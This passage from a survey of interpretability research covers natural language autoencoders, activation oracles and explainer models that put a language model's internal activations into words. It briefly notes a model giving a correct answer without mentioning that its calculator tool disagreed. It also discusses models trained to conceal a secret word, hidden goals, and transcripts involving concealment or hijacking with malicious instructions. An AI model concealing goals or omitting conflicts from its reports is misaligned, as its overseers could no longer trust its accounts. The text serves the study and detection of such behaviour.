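Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, which suggests that better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate.

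The descriptions can be false, but the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning rather than on a private code used by the verbalizer. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly.

Invented details about the input are easy to catch. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The researchers found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These results cover only claims about the text the model was reading. A false claim about the model's reasoning might recur just as often, and nobody can check it against the transcript.

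Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method. In one case, a faulty calculator tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method for tracing influences between activations supported this.

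Šekrst and Geld argue that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. Developers can check a language fault against the training data, but they have no independent record of a hidden goal unless they planted it themselves. Altering the activation and watching what the model does would still give some evidence. Watching only the reconstructor is not enough, since its response to a changed claim can differ from the model's, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues.

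### The cost of reading every token

The verbalizers for Claude write about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A 300,000-token agent run, like the one in the Docent example, would need about 150 million. Training also takes a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

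Describing only some positions can reduce the computation needed. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts that involved concealment or attempts to hijack a model with malicious instructions. They trained a simple predictor to choose positions based on the chat's structure, such as who wrote each part. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the positions kept about 96% of the success rate from describing them all, where success meant that at least one description was about the threat.

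The predictor had learned from labelled examples in which the threat usually appeared in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not choose positions as well.

### Training models on measured answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took a different approach at Transluce and MIT. They first used existing methods to answer questions about a target model, then trained an explainer model to give the same answers. The questions were of three kinds:

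- What kinds of input activate a given feature, meaning a direction in the activations? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be city names.
- How would the output change if part of the activations came from a different prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris?
- Would the answer change without part of the input, such as a hint?

The training minimises

loss = −average of log p(E | q)

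where q is a question and E is the answer from the existing method. For the second and third kinds of question, E comes from an experiment on the target model, so a false prediction raises the loss even if it sounds plausible. A natural language autoencoder has no such check on what it claims about causes.

The table shows results for the first kind of question, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The middle column measures how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The last column measures how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where similar activity would occur. Both scales go up to 100.

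| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the close relative did as well as the copy, and the larger model improved greatly once its activations were aligned with the target's. The advantage may therefore come mostly from similar activations. A copy of the target is still practical for developers because it needs little training. It matched the last method in the table with only 0.8% of the data.

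This approach works only for questions that researchers can already answer for enough examples. The reference descriptions of features are also automated estimates, so an explainer can learn their mistakes. Autoencoders don't need questions, so they are better suited to finding something unexpected. In the language-switching case, researchers would not have known to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

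Other models, known as activation oracles, answer a user's own questions about an activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident answers that were made up. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for ways to estimate how reliable such answers are. For free-text answers, the best indicator was how consistent the oracle's answers were when it was asked the same question 20 times.

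### Do the descriptions add anything to the transcript?

A description of an activation may contain only what a reader could have learned from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods for translating activations into text. On one group of tasks, a language model that saw only the prompt did as well as these methods or better, so those tasks cannot show that a method reveals anything about the internal workings of the model being studied.

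Secrets trained into a model make a better test because the prompt doesn't contain them. Torrielli and colleagues used 12 models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. They used the published autoencoders for the original models and didn't train them further. When they asked the models for the secret, the descriptions contained the right word at 12–25% of positions and either wrong word at no more than 2.8%. The prompts were the same for all three words, so the information must have come from the activations.

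*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had similar success by describing how a model's activations changed after it learned a secret word. On a harder task, detecting whether narrow training had made a model misbehave more broadly, the autoencoders did better than a method without access to the model's internals, but worse than the best existing tools for comparing models.

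It is harder to test whether a description captures how a model reached an answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on mathematics problems. A judge receives the problem, the model's answer, the correct answer and a description, then rates whether the description contains a plausible account of the model's method. An activation counts as a success if any of five descriptions passes. The judge can use the problem and answers to recognise a sensible method, but it can't tell whether the model used that method.
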